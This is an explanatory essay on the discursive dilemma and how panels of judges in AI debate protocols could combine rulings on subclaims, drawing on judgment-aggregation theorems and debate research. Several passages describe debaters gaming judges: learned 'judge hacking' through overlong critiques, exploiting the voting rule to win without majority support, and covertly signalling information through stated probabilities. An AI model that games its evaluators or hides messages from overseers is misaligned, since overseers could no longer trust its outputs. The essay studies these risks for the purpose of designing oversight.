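# The discursive dilemma in AI debate: how a panel of judges should combine its rulings on subclaims

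## What is the discursive dilemma, and how does it reach AI debate?

The discursive dilemma is a problem in group decision-making. When members of a group vote on a conclusion and on the reasons for it, majorities can accept every reason and still reject the conclusion, even though no member holds contradictory views. Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts where several judges sit together, and philosophers and economists have since developed a branch of voting theory from it. The problem can also arise in AI debate, a method of supervising AI in which two AI systems argue over a claim and a judge decides who wins. If a panel replaces the single judge and rules on parts of the claim as well as the whole, the verdict can depend on how the votes are counted.

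Suppose a hospital is considering a triage policy, a set of rules for deciding which patients get treatment first. Everyone agrees that the hospital should adopt the policy (C) if and only if the policy saves more lives (A) and treats patients fairly (B). Three judges hear the arguments and reach these views:

| | A: saves more lives | B: treats patients fairly | C: adopt the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
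| Judge 1 | accept | accept | accept |
| Judge 2 | accept | reject | reject |
| Judge 3 | reject | accept | reject |
| Majority | accept, 2 to 1 | accept, 2 to 1 | reject, 2 to 1 |

Each judge's row follows the rule that everyone agreed on, but the bottom row breaks it. Judge 1 accepts both conditions and so accepts the policy. Judge 2 thinks the policy is unfair and judge 3 thinks it would not save more lives, so each rejects it.

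The top claim, C, is the claim that the whole dispute is about, and A and B are its subclaims. The connection rule is the logical rule that determines the top claim from the subclaims, here "C if and only if A and B". This division is a conjunctive decomposition because C holds only if both subclaims do. A profile is the full table of every judge's rulings on the subclaims and the top claim.

### Two ways to count the same votes

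Under the premise-based rule, the panel takes a majority vote on each subclaim and applies the connection rule to the results. A and B both pass, so the hospital adopts the policy. Under the conclusion-based rule, each judge works out her own verdict on the top claim, and the majority of those verdicts decides. Judges 2 and 3 vote no, so the hospital turns the policy down, even though no judge has changed her mind.

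Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, traced the conflict to the overlap between majorities. Judges 1 and 2 form the majority for A, judges 1 and 3 form the majority for B, and only judge 1 belongs to both. The same conflict can arise in a panel of any size when only a minority of judges accept every subclaim. In a panel of 101, 51 judges can accept A and 51 can accept B with only one judge accepting both, so the policy passes if the panel votes on the subclaims but fails 100 to 1 if it votes on the policy directly. Adding subclaims can widen the gap. If the triage case had a third condition, that the hospital can afford the policy, and each of the three judges rejected a different condition, every condition would pass 2 to 1 but the panel would reject the policy unanimously.

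With a conjunctive decomposition, the premise-based rule can accept a top claim C that the conclusion-based rule rejects, but the reverse cannot happen. If a majority of judges accepts C, those same judges accept A and B, so both subclaims pass too.

The premise-based rule becomes the stricter one when the decomposition is disjunctive, meaning that the top claim needs at least one of its subclaims to be true. In Pettit's example, workers will introduce a time clock if it would raise productivity or if it would reassure everyone that the others are doing their share. One worker believes only that it would raise productivity, another believes only that it would reassure people, and a third believes neither. Each reason fails 2 to 1, so the premise-based rule rejects the clock even though two of the three workers want it.

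### From courts to groups in general

The problem grew out of the study of appeal courts. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, complained that theories of adjudication treated judging as a solitary act, although judges on higher courts almost always sit together. They distinguished votes that collect preferences from votes that collect judgments. Three children choosing between the movies and miniature golf are voting on preferences, and none of them can be wrong about her own. Three racing stewards deciding whether one jockey improperly cut off another are voting on judgments, so if they disagree, at least one of them is mistaken and each has a reason to think again. Kornhauser and Sager held that courts vote on judgments too. So does a debate panel, since its task is to find out whether a claim is right.

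They then showed that judges who each have a coherent view can form a court that has none. In their example, three judges with different theories of free speech rule on three laws, and the majority rulings form a combination that none of the judges holds. This example resembles the triage table, except that none of its rulings is a conclusion that follows from the others.

Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, traces the paradox to a 1992 article by Kornhauser alone, although many accounts date it to the article discussed above. In Mongin's account, it became central only when Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, returned to courts with several judges. In their standard example, which has the same pattern as the triage case, damages require both a valid contract and a breach of it. They named the result the doctrinal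 paradox, after the legal doctrine that connects the issues in a case to its outcome.

Pettit saw that the pattern does not depend on law. His main illustration is a company whose employees own it and must decide whether to give up a pay raise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to give up the raise if the danger is serious and the protection would work, and their votes split exactly as the three judges' do. He preferred the word "discursive" because the problem arises for any group that bases its judgments on reasons. He preferred "dilemma" because the group must choose between two unattractive options, which is not a paradox in the strict sense. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, later agreed that the problem extends beyond courts, writing that such a distribution of views "makes much the same mischief" in political choice.

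Each option gives up something that a panel ought to want. Under the premise-based rule, the panel can justify its verdict by showing that the verdict follows from the rulings on A and B, but a majority of the judges think the verdict is wrong. The conclusion-based rule respects what each judge concluded after weighing everything, but the verdict contradicts the panel's own rulings on the subclaims. Pettit described this as a choice between collective rationality and responsiveness to individuals. He also noticed a less obvious way out, which is for the group to keep rejecting the conclusion and stop supporting one of the premises. For the hospital, that would mean overruling the majority on lives or the majority on fairness, and there is no way to tell from the votes which it should be.

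A single consistent judge never faces this choice, because the two rules always give the same result. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, takes this as a challenge to the old belief that courts with several judges are wiser than a judge sitting alone. At the least, adding judges introduces a new kind of error.

### A conflict of methods and a contradiction

Mongin argues in a 2012 article that the "doctrinal paradox" and the "discursive dilemma" are different problems, and the difference matters for debate. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably.

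The doctrinal paradox occurs whenever the premise-based and conclusion-based rules give different verdicts, so it presupposes that the group knows which propositions are premises and which is the conclusion. The discursive dilemma, in the form that Pettit and Christian List gave it in 2002, drops that distinction. The panel votes on every proposition, including the connection rule. In the triage case it accepts A, accepts B, accepts "C if and only if A and B" by 3 to 0, and rejects C. Those four rulings are logically inconsistent, even if nobody asks which method to use. List and Pettit turned this more abstract version into an impossibility theorem, the first of many.

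Mongin thinks that the abstraction loses something. In a court, the law that links the issues to the outcome is given. The judges apply it, so it is odd to represent it as another proposition they vote on. A panel that only has to give the parties a verdict must pick a method, as a court must. If people reuse the panel's rulings, as premises in a later dispute or as examples for training an AI system, the contradiction itself becomes a problem, because a later reader could use "A", "B" and "not C" to argue either way about the policy.

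### Two AI systems and a judge

AI debate addresses a separate worry about how people can check the work of AI systems that know more than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having a second AI system look for faults in the first one's work. Two systems receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and at the end a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Training repeats the game many times, typically with copies of the same model on both sides, and reinforces whatever wins.

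Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater has a motive to raise whatever would hurt the other, so the judge does not have to think of passports herself. Irving and colleagues hoped that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but said that only experiments could establish whether this holds in a given setting. In a first small test, the judge was an image classifier that saw just six pixels of a handwritten digit. Given random pixels, it classified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

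In that original game, both debaters may give the same answer. Many later designs assign them opposite sides. The proponent argues for accepting the top claim, and the opponent argues against it. In the hospital's case, the proponent argues that the panel should approve the triage policy.

Debaters use subclaims because the top claim is often too large to judge all at once. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that has carried out a research project in the social sciences. The finished paper rests on many separate decisions about data and method, and even an expert would find it very hard to evaluate as a whole, though she may well be able to evaluate one of those decisions. So the debater who defends the paper divides its claim into subclaims, and the dispute narrows, over several rounds if necessary, to something a person can settle. Li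 and colleagues require a simple procedure, equivalent to the connection rule, that derives the answer on the claim from the answers on the subclaims. The classic choice is a logical AND, under which the claim stands if all its supporting subclaims do, as in the triage example. Because the parties agree on the rule before they argue, this kind of debate is more like Mongin's court than like a group that votes on everything.

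### Why a panel, and why its voting rule becomes a target

None of this would cause trouble with one judge, but some subclaims remain hard however finely they are divided. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that existing proposals, including debate, assume a single human can judge each piece clearly and correctly, whereas experts will keep disagreeing on some pieces. How often this happens in practice is still an open question. Whether a triage policy treats patients fairly could clearly be one such subclaim. A single judge's answer may depend more on who was picked as judge than on the policy.

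Bias is a second reason to use several judges. A judge who already believes a false statement may keep believing it whatever the other side argues, and Irving and colleagues listed a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges as a possible remedy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested panels of three to seven judges for much the same reason, noting that earlier debate experiments had relied on one judge at a time. Their judges chose between two statements and did not rule on subclaims, so the discursive dilemma could not arise. It can arise only when a claim is split into subclaims and the judges on a panel disagree about them. There are strong reasons both to split claims and to use panels, so designers of debates will be tempted to do both.

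An ordinary committee may occasionally produce the awkward profile by accident, but a debater has a reason to bring it about. Carro and colleagues call it "judge hacking" when AI systems learn to exploit the biases of the people or models that judge them. Training can produce this without anyone intending it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. One copy of the model wrote solutions, another wrote critiques, and the judge voted eight times on each exchange. If six of the eight votes went to the solution, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

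On the whole, the results favored debate. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its answers got worse, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. But this held only after the researchers capped the length of the critiques. In early runs without a cap, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless designers restrict the players.

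A voting rule helps set the reward, just as a judge's preference for length does. In the triage profile, the premise-based rule makes the proponent win and the conclusion-based rule makes the opponent win, though the judges' opinions are the same. A proponent who trains under the premise-based rule can win by persuading judges 1 and 2 on lives and judges 1 and 3 on fairness, even if only judge 1 thinks the hospital should adopt the policy. An opponent who trains under the conclusion-based rule can win by giving two judges one doubt each, even if they doubt different premises and neither doubt has a majority. Neither debater has to understand voting theory, since training reinforces whatever wins. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment voted on one question per problem, so the experiment gives evidence about a judge's errors but doesn't test voting rules. Still, training picked up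 the judge's preference for long critiques on its own, so it would be surprising if it didn't also pick up a rule under which a debater can win without convincing most of the panel.

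## Which aggregation rule does a debate protocol already use?

Most debate protocols assume a single judge, so their designers have not had to choose between the premise-based and conclusion-based rules. If a panel replaces that judge, the question it answers determines the rule. The panel is in effect using the premise-based rule if it rules only on the last point in dispute, and the conclusion-based rule if it reads the whole debate and votes on the top claim.

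### A recursive debate, step by step

In a recursive debate, the proponent divides the top claim into subclaims and commits to all of them, and the opponent picks one to dispute. They repeat this with each disputed subclaim until they reach one simple enough to judge directly. Computer scientists call such a claim a leaf, because the divisions form a tree and nothing branches below it. The judge rules only on the disputed leaf, and that ruling decides the debate.

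Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose the proponent claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. It has to split the total, and says that 15 lie below 50 and 11 lie above. The first count is right, so the opponent disputes the second, which the proponent then has to split too. Wherever the proponent puts the extra prime, the opponent can dispute the count that includes it. After at most seven splits, the proponent is defending a claim about one number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 times 13, so the proponent loses, and the judge has only had to check some addition and test one number.

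One ruling can decide the whole tree because the proponent has committed to every part of it and the opponent has a strong incentive to attack the weakest part. This only works if the opponent can find that part.

### A panel at the leaf

Judges may well disagree about whether a triage policy is fair, even if they would soon agree on whether 91 is prime. Suppose a panel rules on the leaf by majority vote. In the triage case, the opponent has to dispute either A (lives) or B (fairness). Judges 1 and 2 would uphold A, and judges 1 and 3 would uphold B, so the proponent wins either way, as under the premise-based rule. The opponent cannot use both judge 2's objection to B and judge 3's objection to A, because the panel rules on only one subclaim.

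The same holds for any conjunctive claim, provided that the opponent always disputes the subclaim with the fewest supporters. If that subclaim has a majority, so do all the others, and both the leaf panel and the premise-based rule accept the top claim. If it has no majority, both reject the top claim. In a disjunctive decomposition, the proponent chooses to defend the subclaim with the most supporters. For Pettit's time clock, the best-supported reason has one vote out of three, so both the leaf panel and the premise-based rule reject the clock. This is an inference from how recursive debate works, not a published theorem about panels.

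On a conjunctive claim, an opponent that disputes the wrong subclaim can only help the proponent. Suppose that judge 1 came to think the policy unfair, so that B had one supporter and A still had two. The opponent would win by disputing B. If it disputed A instead, it would lose 2 to 1, although the premise-based rule would reject the policy. A bad choice cannot defeat a claim that the premise-based rule would accept, because every subclaim of such a claim has majority support. A weak opponent therefore lets through still more claims that most judges reject.

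Even a capable opponent may be unable to find the weak point. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In their example, a dishonest proponent claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The proponent divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. A quick test shows both debaters that a factor exists, but neither can work out which range it is in, so the opponent has to guess which subclaim to dispute.

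### A panel that votes on the whole claim

In the experiments of Carro and colleagues, each judge on the panel evaluated the debate individually before interacting with the others. The voting protocols then applied the conclusion-based rule by taking a majority vote of those verdicts, in some cases weighted by the judges' confidence. Kenton and colleagues also asked for an overall ruling. In one prompt, they told the judge model that its decision "hinges solely on the correctness of Alice's original solution", where Alice is the copy of the model that wrote the solution.

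The wording of such instructions can change the verdict. Suppose the debate over the triage policy has narrowed to fairness. If the three judges have to decide whether the policy is fair, they uphold it 2 to 1. The same judges, reading the same transcript, reject it 2 to 1 if they have to decide whether the hospital should adopt it, because judge 3 still doubts that it would save more lives, which the debaters may never have discussed. Whoever writes the instructions therefore chooses an aggregation rule, perhaps without noticing.

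When a claim is too large to judge whole, a conclusion-based verdict has to come from each judge's own answers on the leaves. The direct method is to ask every judge about every leaf and apply the connection rule to each judge's answers separately. If each claim has q subclaims and the debaters divide d times, there are q^d leaves. Three subclaims and five rounds of division give 243 leaves, so a panel of three would have to give 729 rulings.

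A less demanding method is to hold a separate debate in front of each judge and count the verdicts. In the triage case, the opponent would dispute the claim about fairness in front of judge 2 and the claim about lives in front of judge 3, and win both debates. Each judge rules on only one leaf, but the debaters have to argue three times and predict what each judge thinks instead of what the panel thinks, which gives them a reason to tailor their arguments to individual judges.

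| What a panel of three does | Rule it amounts to | Triage verdict | Rulings needed for 243 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on one disputed leaf | Premise-based | Adopt | 3 |
| Reads the transcript and votes on the top claim | Conclusion-based | Reject | 3, each on the whole claim |
| Rules on every leaf, with a verdict worked out for each judge | Conclusion-based | Reject | 729 |
| Hears a separate debate for each judge | Conclusion-based | Reject | 3, in three debates |

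Designers may also want to send each subclaim to a different panel, with statisticians ruling on the subclaim about lives and ethicists on the one about fairness. No judge's view of the whole claim is then recorded, so nobody can tell whether the two rules would conflict, though they may. If two-thirds of all potential judges accept A and two-thirds accept B, the share who accept both could be anywhere from one-third to two-thirds, and separate votes on A and B cannot narrow that range.

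The same information can be lost when an AI model replaces the judges. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human judgments, since people do not have time to judge every debate. A model trained on pooled votes on single leaves would learn how many judges accept each leaf, but not whether the same judges accept all of them.

### Judges as oracles

In theorems about when an honest debater can win, researchers model the judge as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no. A deterministic oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, while a stochastic oracle answers at random, with a fixed probability of "yes" for each question. The debaters argue about the result of a procedure that consults the oracle at many steps and combines the answers. Running the whole procedure would take far too many human judgments, so the aim is to establish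 its result with only a few.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) shows that the number of judgments need not grow with the length of the procedure. In its simplest protocol for a deterministic oracle, one debater writes out every step, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater can win with little more work than running the procedure takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The main limitation is that a debater must be able to write out a complete argument that people could check given enough time.

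A panel majority can serve as a deterministic oracle. If the panel is fixed and odd in number, and each member always answers a given question the same way, the majority's answer is a fixed function of the question. The proof doesn't require the answers to come from one person. But the theorem then certifies the result that the procedure computes from the majority's answers. For the triage policy, the majority answers yes to A and yes to B, so the certified result is to adopt a policy that most of the panel rejects. This too is an inference, but a short one, because the theorem has no separate term for what the judges think of the top claim.

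A designer could instead build in the conclusion-based rule by having each question name a judge as well as a subclaim ("Does judge 2 accept that the policy is fair?"). The procedure would work out each judge's verdict and then take the majority. In the triage case, the proponent would have to name two judges who accept the policy, and the opponent could win by pointing to judge 2's answer on fairness or judge 3's answer on lives. Only one judge would then have to answer a question. This combines the separate debates into one, though the debaters still have to predict individual judges. The theorems apply to whatever procedure the designer writes, so they do not favor either rule. A procedure that takes a majority at each leaf uses the premise-based rule.

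Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also cover a stochastic oracle, which they consider necessary for most real situations. In their example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn, and the AI leaves out a study because it judges the method flawed. The AI must state how likely a person is to agree, say three-quarters. If the other debater objects, several human raters consider the question, and the AI wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters. The protocol therefore already has a panel rule on a leaf, but it compares the panel's vote share with the AI's forecast instead of taking the majority.

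This version of the theorem requires that small changes in the oracle's probabilities change the procedure's chance of a "yes" by at most K times as much. The number of judgments is constant for a given K, but the constant is large. For K = 1, the published formula gives about 20 million samples of a single disputed answer. Constants in such proofs are usually loose, so the result is better read as describing how the number of judgments grows than as estimating how many human raters would have to make.

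The triage case also changes if the oracle answers each question by picking one of the three judges at random. The chance of a "yes" is then two-thirds on both lives and fairness. The model treats the two answers as independent, so both come out "yes" with probability 4/9. If the same judge answered both questions, the probability would be 1/3, because only judge 1 accepts both, but the model cannot record that two answers came from the same judge. The theorem also gives no guarantee for a probability of 4/9, since it covers only procedures that answer "yes" more than two-thirds or less than one-third of the time. A designer could fix that by having the procedure ask each question many times and take the majority, which again gives the premise-based verdict.

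Later work further reduces how much the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of the debate and its input a judge has to inspect. For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, this number grows only with the logarithm of the input's size, so an input of a million bits needs about 20. Most of these bits only tell the judge where to look. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who follows a fixed procedure, and the paper leaves open how many queries about human values would add to the total. The result therefore does not yet apply to judges who disagree about fairness.

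All of these theorems concern the verdict, but a debater can have other aims. A debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe might choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied the 2023 protocol with a stochastic oracle whose answers are independent. They showed that a debater can shift its stated probabilities slightly to convey information about some other matter, while keeping almost the same chance of winning. These small shifts add up over many rounds. As a partial remedy, the other debater can challenge a consistent drift over recent rounds. Honest reporting then still wins at least 60% of the time when the claim is true, while a debater whose shifts are large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time.

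For a panel, this freedom probably matters more under the conclusion-based rule. Judges who follow their instructions should not let hints about lives in a debate over fairness affect their ruling on fairness, but those hints could easily affect their vote on the whole policy.

### How much disagreement a claim can bear

The obfuscated arguments problem led to protocols that limit how much a claim may depend on any one subclaim. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), the proponent divides the claim as usual, but the opponent only estimates the probability that each subclaim is true and does not have to find the flaw. The proponent then picks a subclaim whose estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until a human judgment settles the last round. If the proponent has hidden a flaw so well that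 even it cannot find the flaw, it will struggle to show that any estimate is wrong.

An honest proponent comes out ahead against any opponent if it knows the answers to its subclaims and the division is stable. Against a dishonest proponent, some opponent with comparable computing power can win on average. The oracle is deterministic. A division is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the result is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. This definition dates from a July 2026 revision, which corrected an error in the original theorem.

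Li and colleagues showed that ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a known quantity in computer science, and calculated it for common connection rules. If a claim needs all of its q subclaims and all are true, ρ equals q. If it needs only a majority and two-thirds of the subclaims are true, ρ is 4, regardless of the number of subclaims. But if a proponent argues that a claim holds because exactly 50 of 99 published papers support it, a single bad paper among the 50 would overturn the argument.

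In their own protocol, the opponent can win at once by showing that a division is too sensitive. Otherwise it picks a subclaim at random, weighted towards those that matter more. One run catches a false top claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so the debaters repeat the debate roughly ρ^d times, multiplied by a further factor to make failure unlikely. Honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and no protocol can use substantially fewer queries while treating human judgment as a black box. The oracle is again a fixed function. If a panel majority replaces it, a single run may miss the one subclaim that the panel would reject, which helps the proponent. Repeating the debate corrects this, but the panel must rule on many more leaves.

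Stability was meant to measure the effect of errors, but it also limits when the discursive dilemma can occur. If at most a fraction ε of the judges disagrees with the majority on each subclaim, then a randomly chosen judge's answer to each subclaim differs from the majority's with probability at most ε. By the definition of stability, her verdict on the top claim then differs from the premise-based verdict with probability at most ρε. This means that at most a fraction ρε of the panel disagrees with the premise-based verdict, and if ρε is less than half, the premise-based and conclusion-based rules must agree. None of these papers draws this conclusion, but it follows from the definition when the majority's answers replace the true ones.

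In the triage case, ρ is 2 and a third of the judges dissent on each subclaim, so the formula allows at most two-thirds of the judges to reject the policy, and exactly two-thirds do. If more than three-quarters of a panel accepted each subclaim, the two rules could not conflict.

Deeper debates leave much less room for dissent, because the factor ρ applies again at every level. With three rounds of division into three subclaims, all of them necessary, there are 27 leaves, and the guarantee requires fewer than 1 in 54 judges to dissent on any leaf. For a panel of ordinary size, that means unanimity on every leaf. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the rules will often agree without unanimity, for instance when the same few judges dissent every time. But in those cases nobody can confirm from vote totals alone that the rules agree.

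### Allowing for wrong answers

Real judges make mistakes, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left open what happens when an oracle answers some questions wrongly. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) studied procedures whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the answers changes. For these procedures, one AI system can prove its result to a judge without an opponent, because the judge can spot-check the answers. They think it is natural to require human judgment to be this robust, and suggest achieving this by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

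A majority vote helps against random slips, because if judges misread a question only now and then, the panel will usually outvote the one who did. But judges 2 and 3 hold different settled views and would vote the same way if asked again. A conjunctive claim also lacks the robustness that Chen and colleagues need, since changing one answer is enough to overturn it.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have proposed a way to keep using debate when some of the judges' answers are wrong. They assume that the judges are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which. The opponent may reject the judges' answers on a class of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the total. When the debate depends on one of these questions, the opponent supplies the answer. With ideal debaters, the proponent then wins only if it has an argument that would survive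 any set of errors of that size. Nobody could write out the whole class, so the protocol uses a frozen copy of the opponent to determine whether a given question belongs to it, and checks random samples to make sure the copy does not reject too many.

The fraction ε is hard to define because it depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong on very few of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters steer toward questions that people get wrong. Also, the questions that matter to any one top claim are a tiny part of all possible questions, so an opponent that knows the top claim might be able to reject every one of them. The institute's researchers suggest estimating ε by giving larger and more expert teams more time on the same questions, or by raising it until the method stops being useful and then lowering it slightly, but neither suggestion settles which questions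 to count.

The proposal is also a poor fit for a panel because it counts wrong answers across questions and ignores how many judges dissented on each. An opponent allowed to reject the panel's answer on fairness would defeat the triage policy, as the conclusion-based rule does, but it would also defeat the policy if all three judges had found it fair. And the panel's answers on the leaves may not be wrong. If the policy does save more lives and does treat patients fairly, the majority was right on both leaves, and the 2-to-1 vote against adopting the policy was the mistake.

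## Can any rule avoid the conflict between premises and conclusion?

The premise-based and conclusion-based rules each have a serious defect. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) proved that no rule can meet all of a short list of modest demands when a panel rules on two claims and their conjunction. Any rule for such a panel must give up at least one of the demands, and in a debate the choice of which to give up often decides who wins.

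### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers any rule that takes every judge's rulings and returns rulings for the panel. There are four demands:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible profile, provided that each judge is consistent and rules on every proposition.
- Collective rationality: the panel's rulings meet the same standard as each judge's. The panel accepts either a proposition or its negation, never both, and accepts whatever follows from its other rulings.
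- Anonymity: the result stays the same if the judges swap ballots, so no judge counts for more than another.
- Systematicity: if the same judges accept two propositions, the panel treats the two propositions alike, and it applies the same standard in every profile.

A designer of debates has good reason to want universal domain, because nobody can know in advance how the judges will split, especially when a debater benefits from splitting them. Systematicity is easier to dispute, and List and Pettit themselves call it demanding. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) separates systematicity into independence, which means the panel's ruling on a proposition depends only on the judges' votes on that proposition, and neutrality, which means the panel uses the same standard for every proposition.

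The triage table is enough to prove the theorem for three judges. A (the policy saves more lives), B (it treats patients fairly) and "not C" (the hospital should not adopt it) each have exactly two supporters. Anonymity means the result can't depend on which two judges support a proposition, and systematicity means it can't depend on which proposition they support. The panel must therefore accept all three propositions or none.

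If the panel accepts all three, it accepts both conditions but rejects the policy, which breaks the connection rule. If it accepts none, it has to accept their opposites, because it must rule on everything. It then holds that the policy saves no more lives and is unfair, but that the hospital should adopt it, which also breaks the connection rule.

For larger odd panels, List and Pettit add judges in pairs, one who accepts everything and one who rejects everything, so that the three propositions still have equal support. For even panels, they arrange a tie on C, which forces the panel to accept either both C and its negation or neither. The proof does not assume majority voting, so it also applies to a rule that requires two-thirds of the votes or one that adopts the minority view.

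### What the two familiar rules give up

The premise-based rule works for every profile, treats the judges equally and always produces consistent rulings. But it gives up independence for the top claim, C, because the panel's ruling on C depends on votes about other propositions. In the triage table, only judge 1 accepts the policy, yet the premise-based rule adopts it. If judges 2 and 3 instead rejected both conditions, the votes on the policy would stay the same, but the rule would reject it.

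The conclusion-based rule gives up completeness because it produces no rulings on the subclaims. That matters only if people want to know why the policy failed or want to reuse the panel's rulings later.

The premise-based rule is one of many sequential rules, under which a panel votes on propositions in a fixed order and skips any vote that its earlier rulings have already settled. The order can change the verdict. In the triage case it works out as follows:

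| Order | Settled by vote | Settled by logic | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Accept A, accept B | Accept C | Proponent |
| A, C, B | Accept A, reject C | Reject B | Opponent |
| B, C, A | Accept B, reject C | Reject A | Opponent |

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, proved that the order of voting can affect the result unless the panel could have voted on everything at once without contradicting itself. Whoever sets the order therefore has power over the result in exactly the cases where the panel needs an order. List and Pettit point out that one person's premise can be another's conclusion, which counts against voting on the subclaims first, even though that order seems natural in a debate. A judge who feels sure that the policy is wrong may infer that it must fail one of the conditions, even if she cannot yet tell which.

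A panel can give up anonymity instead. List and Pettit describe groups that let one person decide, perhaps subject to appeal, whenever the majority rulings conflict, much as company directors keep a company's positions coherent. On the triage panel, the proponent would win if judge 1 had that power, and the opponent would win if judge 2 or judge 3 had it. The verdict would again depend on which judge was picked, a problem that a panel is supposed to reduce.

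### When the whole panel rejects the verdict

The theorem may prove less than it appears to, since a panel has an obvious reason to treat a top claim differently from its subclaims. To address this objection, Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, required independence only for the premises. They also required the panel to agree with the judges whenever the judges are unanimous on any proposition. This concedes very little to the conclusion-based rule, since it protects the judges' verdict on the top claim only when that verdict is unanimous.

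With two necessary subclaims and an odd number of judges, majority voting on the subclaims meets both requirements. Suppose all nine judges on a panel reject the policy. Each must reject A or B, so the two subclaims get at least nine rejections in total, and at least one of them gets five or more. That subclaim fails, so the policy does too.

This argument fails when there is a third necessary subclaim. If each of the nine judges rejects one subclaim, and the rejections are spread evenly, every subclaim passes 6 to 3 even though no judge accepts the policy.

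Dietrich and Mongin worked out exactly when the two requirements leave no acceptable rule. Their conditions use the idea of a minimal inconsistent set, a set of propositions that cannot all be true together, though any smaller selection from it can. Given the connection rule, the set containing A, B and "not C" is one. The negation of a premise also counts as a premise here. The conditions are:

- Some minimal inconsistent set contains at least three premises.
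- Some minimal inconsistent set becomes consistent if two of its premises change to their negations.
- A chain of conditional entailments leads from every premise to every other. One premise conditionally entails another if it implies it with the help of further propositions on the agenda, and those further propositions are compatible both with the first premise and with the denial of the second.

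If all three conditions hold and there are at least three judges, any rule that meets the two requirements and gives complete, consistent rulings is a dictatorship on the premises, meaning that the panel's ruling on each premise always matches that of one fixed judge. If the panel may leave some questions open, the rule can also be an oligarchy, in which the panel accepts a premise only when every member of a fixed group does. If the premises settle every other proposition, a dictator also decides the top claim. If any of the three conditions fails, other rules are possible.

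The triage case has an acceptable rule because none of its minimal inconsistent sets contains three premises. With three necessary subclaims, there is such a set. A judge who rejects the policy and accepts two of the subclaims has to reject the third. But rejecting one subclaim never forces a ruling on another, so the chain of forced rulings breaks and an acceptable rule still exists. Dietrich and Mongin's results imply that this rule cannot use the same standard for accepting a subclaim as for rejecting it.

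One such rule accepts a subclaim only if more than two-thirds of the judges do. If all nine judges reject the policy, at least one of the three subclaims has three or more rejections, so it falls short of the seven votes it needs. The rule still settles every question, since a subclaim that falls short is rejected. But the opponent can now defeat a subclaim by convincing three of the nine judges.

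The theorem's conditions all hold for a claim that needs at least three of its five subclaims. Suppose judge 1 accepts only subclaims 1 and 2, judge 2 accepts only 2 and 3, and judge 3 accepts only 1 and 3. Each judge rejects the top claim because it is one subclaim short, but subclaims 1, 2 and 3 each pass 2 to 1, so the premise-based rule accepts the top claim. By the theorem, no other way of voting separately on the subclaims can rule out such results unless one judge decides everything. This is awkward for debate, because Li and colleagues' work on stability gives designers a reason to prefer claims like this one, which can survive the loss of a few subclaims.

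A designer could let a unanimous vote on the top claim override the rulings on subclaims. A proponent could then no longer win a debate without convincing at least one judge of the top claim. But the panel would have to withdraw a ruling on some subclaim or leave the contradiction in place, and the override would not apply if even one judge accepted the top claim.

### Requiring more than a majority

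Panels can also avoid contradictions by ruling only when enough judges agree. Dietrich and List calculated how many must agree if every proposition and every negation needs the same number of votes. With n judges, the rulings are certain to be consistent if and only if that number is greater than n − n/z, where z is the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set.

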